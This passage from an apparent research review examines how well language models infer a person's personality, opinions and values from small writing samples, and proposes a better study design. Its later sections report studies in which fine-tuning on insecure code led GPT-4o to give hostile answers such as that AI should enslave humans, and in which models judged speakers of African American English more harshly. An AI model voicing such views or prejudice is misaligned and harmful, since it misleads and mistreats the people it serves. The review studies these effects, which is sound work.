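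The scores give some reason to suspect this. On a scale from 1 to 5, the interviewees averaged 2.7 for conscientiousness and 2.6 for agreeableness. Piastra and Catellani's Twitter users took the same ten-item questionnaire and averaged 3.7 and 3.5 after conversion to that scale. The interviewees' scores were also about twice as spread out. One or two groups with very unusual scores could produce this pattern. A high correlation among the firefighters alone would be better evidence that the model had detected personality.

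This kind of training needs questionnaires from hundreds of other people. DITTO and few-shot prompting use only the user's texts, so the weaker results from prompted models better indicate what a model could infer about the user with either method.

### Four letters on set topics

*Can ChatGPT Read Who You Are?* (2023) is the study whose writing samples most resemble a handful of emails. Its 155 Czech participants each wrote four texts of about 200 words: a cover letter, a letter from a holiday, a complaint and an apology. Because everyone had the same four tasks, the choice of topic revealed little about the writer, though what people complained about still could.

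The study's abstract describes ChatGPT as competitive with human raters. Di Cursi and colleagues read the results differently, and report that both the raters and the participants' partners consistently outperformed the model. They also note that the model often rated people high on a trait and rarely low. A model that rates nearly everyone as agreeable will often be right, since most people consider themselves agreeable, but its ratings reveal little about any one person.

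The purpose of a text affects how much it reveals about its writer. Di Cursi and colleagues describe an experiment by Peters and colleagues in which 600 people chatted with GPT-4. The model's personality estimates correlated with self-ratings at about 0.45 when its task in the chat was to assess personality, and they were least accurate when it acted as an ordinary assistant. People asking for help with a spreadsheet have little reason to talk about themselves. Neither do the writers of many emails, so those emails are poorer evidence of personality than a diary of the same length.

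### Opinions and simulated individuals

Researchers usually predict someone's opinions from that person's earlier survey answers, which should be easier than predicting them from emails. *PERSONAEDIT* (Huang, Chen and Yen, 2026) did this for 30 Americans who had answered questions on many social and political topics. The table shows how often models chose each person's actual answer to a new question, depending on what the prompt contained.

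| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None about the person | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| Three of the person's answers to similar questions | 43.0% | 48.4% |
| Demographics, such as age, gender and income | 41.4% | 49.7% |
| Both | 44.6% | 51.5% |

With all this information, GPT-5.4 was still wrong about half the time. Demographics alone produced 12 of its 14 points of improvement, and adding the person's own answers gained less than two more, so it was mostly predicting what people in the same demographic group tend to think.

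Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned the smaller model on 200 of each person's answers. This raised its accuracy to 44.7 per cent without any personal information in the prompt, and to 47.0 per cent with both kinds. The 200 answers improved the model by about 11 points, but they were direct statements of opinion and contain far more information about a person's politics than seven emails about films and recipes would.

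Some researchers try to build a "digital twin", a model that answers as a particular person would. In the best-known study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and put the transcripts in a model's prompt. The simulations matched participants' answers to a long-running social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. Simulations based only on demographics reached about 71 per cent on the same measure.

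Later results are less impressive, partly because they measure something harder. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) points out that a study can calculate correlations across one person's answers to many questions, or across many people's answers to one question. Suppose people rate holidays, taxes and dentists from 1 to 5, and the average ratings are 4.5, 2.5 and 1.5. A digital twin that gives these averages for everybody will correlate at above 0.99 with someone who answers 5, 2 and 1. But it gives everyone the same answer to any single question, so it can't predict who likes dentists more than average.

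When the researchers compared people on each question, the twins' answers correlated modestly with the people's own answers, about as strongly as height correlates with intelligence. Detailed information about a person helped distinguish that person from others, but it hardly made the twins better at reproducing exact answers than a model with no information about the person.

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated personas based on Dutch survey panel members' earlier answers. The personas came closer to the group's overall pattern of answers, especially on subjects tied to stable traits and values, but their predictions for individuals remained limited. Errors about individuals may cancel out in a poll, but they don't for an assistant serving a single user.

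In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) simulated 500 members of a German panel and reached 78.8 per cent accuracy on 183 new questions with their best set-up. The models did better when given a person's past answers than when given a summary of them. Raw examples also worked better on average than written profiles in the tests of PROSE.

### An interview compared with a handful of emails

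The two-hour interviews by Park, Zou and colleagues produced transcripts averaging about 6,500 words. The *Tenet* email has about 150 words, so four emails of that length would total less than a tenth of an interview. The difference in subject matter is probably more important. The interviewer asked about people's lives and their views on social issues, and followed up on interesting answers. Someone who describes growing up in a union household gives a model a good clue to their opinion of strikes, but an email recommending a film for its special effects gives no such clue, however well the model learns its style.

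*From direct scoring to cue integration* argues that diaries, social media posts and interviews are not interchangeable in personality tests, because they prompt people to say different things and to refer to themselves more or less directly. Success with one kind of text is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another. An assistant would learn more about its user's opinions by asking a few questions than by studying more emails.

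Interviews also seem to predict people's choices less well than their opinions. Park, Zou and colleagues had their simulated people play economic games, which involve decisions such as how much money to share with a stranger. The simulated decisions correlated with the real participants' decisions 66 per cent as strongly as the participants' own decisions correlated across two sessions. This is still a respectable result, but it required far more information about each person than an email assistant would usually have.

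### Values in text

Psychologists often measure values with questionnaires based on Shalom Schwartz's theory, which distinguishes basic values such as tradition, achievement and benevolence. *AI and My Values* (2026) used a version with 57 items, three for each of 19 values. Some people give high ratings to everything, so the researchers subtracted each person's average rating from their scores. The adjusted scores show how much each value matters to a person relative to their other values.

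The same study had a chatbot chat casually with participants and extracted their values from what they said. A chat about going to a rodeo suggested that one person valued stimulation and tradition. Another participant's guilt about a PhD suggested achievement and self-direction. In both cases, the evidence is what the person talked about, so the inference would be the same whether someone described the rodeo in formal prose or in slang.

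Values extracted from a person's writing do seem to be meaningful when there is enough text. *Whose Values?* (2025) describes an earlier project that built value profiles of 19,000 Reddit users from 11.4 million comments, or about 600 comments each. The more two users' profiles differed, the more the users tended to disagree. This is evidence that the profiles describe what people argue for. But it doesn't show that the profiles match what the users would report about themselves, and people who argue a lot online may not express the same values elsewhere.

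*EAVIT* (2025) compared values extracted from texts with questionnaire answers, but GPT-4 wrote the texts. The researchers gave it a person's answers to ten questions about values and had it discuss 20 social topics as that person. A second system then recovered the values from the discussions. The comparison has the same weakness as PLUME, where a simulated user writes from a list of preferences. The values must be in the text because the writer was told to express them.

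If the demonstrations are drafts that a model wrote and the user edited, as DITTO allows, some of the values in them may come from the model. *Whose Values?* cites a study in which language models rewrote comments from heated online discussions about homosexuality and Islam. The rewritten comments expressed conservative values less and benevolence more.

A model's predictions could match a person's questionnaire answers perfectly and still be wrong about their values. *Value Portrait* (2025) treats self-reports as the best practical standard but acknowledges that people may lack insight into their values and don't always act on them.

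### Judgements based on dialect

Models draw conclusions about people from style alone, and some of these conclusions are prejudices. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) paired tweets in African American English with versions in standard American English that had the same meaning, and asked models what the speakers were like. The models associated the dialect with more negative adjectives and less prestigious jobs. In invented criminal cases, they were more likely to convict speakers of African American English and to sentence them to death. The same models could be quite positive about African Americans when a prompt mentioned race openly.

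Because the meaning stayed the same, the models must have responded to the dialect. This makes the experiment a better test of inference from style than most of the personality studies, but its results are a reason for caution. A personal assistant that has seen its user's emails might suggest worse jobs to someone who writes in a dialect, and the user would have no way of knowing why. The user might notice and delete a line such as "has modest career ambitions" in a written profile, but couldn't see the same assumption in an adapter's weights.

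The type of text can also mislead a model. In Piastra and Catellani's study, the students' ratings of their own neuroticism averaged −0.01 on a scale from −0.5 to +0.5, while GPT-4o's ratings of them averaged +0.38. People who have to write down their thoughts for 20 minutes will probably mention their worries, and the model seems to have treated those worries as a sign of an anxious personality. Similarly, a model could rate someone as anxious because their only demonstrations are apologies to a landlord.

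### When narrow training changes a model's views

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of text can change its behaviour on others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying insecure code without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. These answers largely disappeared when the training requests explained that the insecure code was for a computer security class, so the effect depended on the apparent intention behind the code as well as the code itself.

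Training a model on something as small as vocabulary can also change its answers on unrelated subjects. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025) describes models trained to use outdated names for birds. When asked about things other than birds, the models sometimes answered as if they were living in the nineteenth century, and one named the telegraph as a major recent invention.

The training data contained nothing about telegraphs. The model had presumably learned from its original training that people who use such names for birds lived at a certain time, and fine-tuning made it write more like them in general. Training on a user's emails could have a similar effect. If the emails are full of slang, the model may adopt opinions that are common among people who write that way. The user might share those opinions, but the model would be relying on patterns among groups of people,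 as GPT-5.4 did when it guessed better after being told someone's age and income. The opinions would be wrong for a user who writes like the group but thinks differently, such as a retired judge who likes slang.

We don't know whether DITTO's training is strong enough to do this. It makes 40 small updates to an adapter using seven texts, far fewer than the 6,000 examples of insecure code. But the same training made Mistral worse at programming, so it affects more than emails and essays.

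### DITTO's essay on marijuana

One sample that Shaikh and colleagues print looks like evidence that DITTO learned a student's opinion. The student's essay and DITTO's essay on Denver's marijuana decision both support legalisation and mention police time. The student also says that the government can tax alcohol effectively, and DITTO's essay mentions revenue for the city. DITTO's essay then dismisses an objection about children with "Fine, add a proviso", which has no counterpart in the printed part of the student's essay.

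However, agreement on a popular view is weak evidence that a model has learned a particular student's opinion. Suppose that 70 per cent of students support legalisation, and that a model which has only learned to sound like a student does so equally often. A model that had learned this student's supportive opinion might express it 95 per cent of the time. A match would then favour the view that DITTO had learned the student's opinion by only 1.36 to one. If the student had opposed legalisation and DITTO had matched that view, the same assumptions would give odds of about 3.2 to one.

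DITTO's training texts may also have included the student's opinion on the test topic. The students in CMCC wrote about six topics, and Shaikh and colleagues used 12 texts by each student, seven of them for training. If the 12 texts were an email and a blog post on each topic, there is a 64 per cent chance (seven in eleven) that the training set included the student's other text on the same topic as a given test text. The test prompt could still have been new, because the researchers split the data by text and do not report keeping topics apart.

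The benchmark can't show whether a model can predict a student's opinions, because GPT-4 judged only which text seemed more like the author's. An essay in the student's voice that opposed legalising marijuana might have scored just as well. Researchers could use the same corpus to test for this by removing all of a student's texts on one topic, such as the Catholic Church, training on the rest, and checking whether the model's text on the missing topic matches the student's position. The result would be meaningful only if the model did better than always choosing the most common opinion, and better than a model trained on another student's texts.

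### Testing one person's values

None of the studies described here trains a model on one person's writing and then tests whether it can predict that person's values in unrelated situations. Participants in such an experiment would each write a few emails for the same set of tasks, so that the choice of topic reveals nothing about them. They would also complete a values questionnaire and decide what to do in situations where two values conflict, such as whether to forward a long thread or summarise it. The researchers would train an adapter on each person's emails and give the adapted model the same questions and decisions.

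The comparisons matter more than the model's overall score. A model that hasn't been trained on the person's emails shows how accurate the most common answers would be, and adding the person's age, gender and occupation to the prompt shows how much demographics improve the predictions. The most informative comparison is with an adapter trained on the emails of another participant with the same demographics. If that adapter predicts the first person's values as well as their own adapter does, the model has learned about a type of person rather than an individual. The researchers could also train on versions of each person's emails rewritten in neutral prose. If the predictions were just as accurate, they would depend on what the person said rather than how they said it.

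Participants would have to answer every question again two weeks later, because no model can be expected to predict answers that people themselves change. The study would also have to be much larger than DITTO's user study, which had 16 participants. If emails predict a value with a correlation of 0.2, the study would need about 194 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the correlation. With 16 people, the standard error would be about 0.28, which is larger than the correlation itself.
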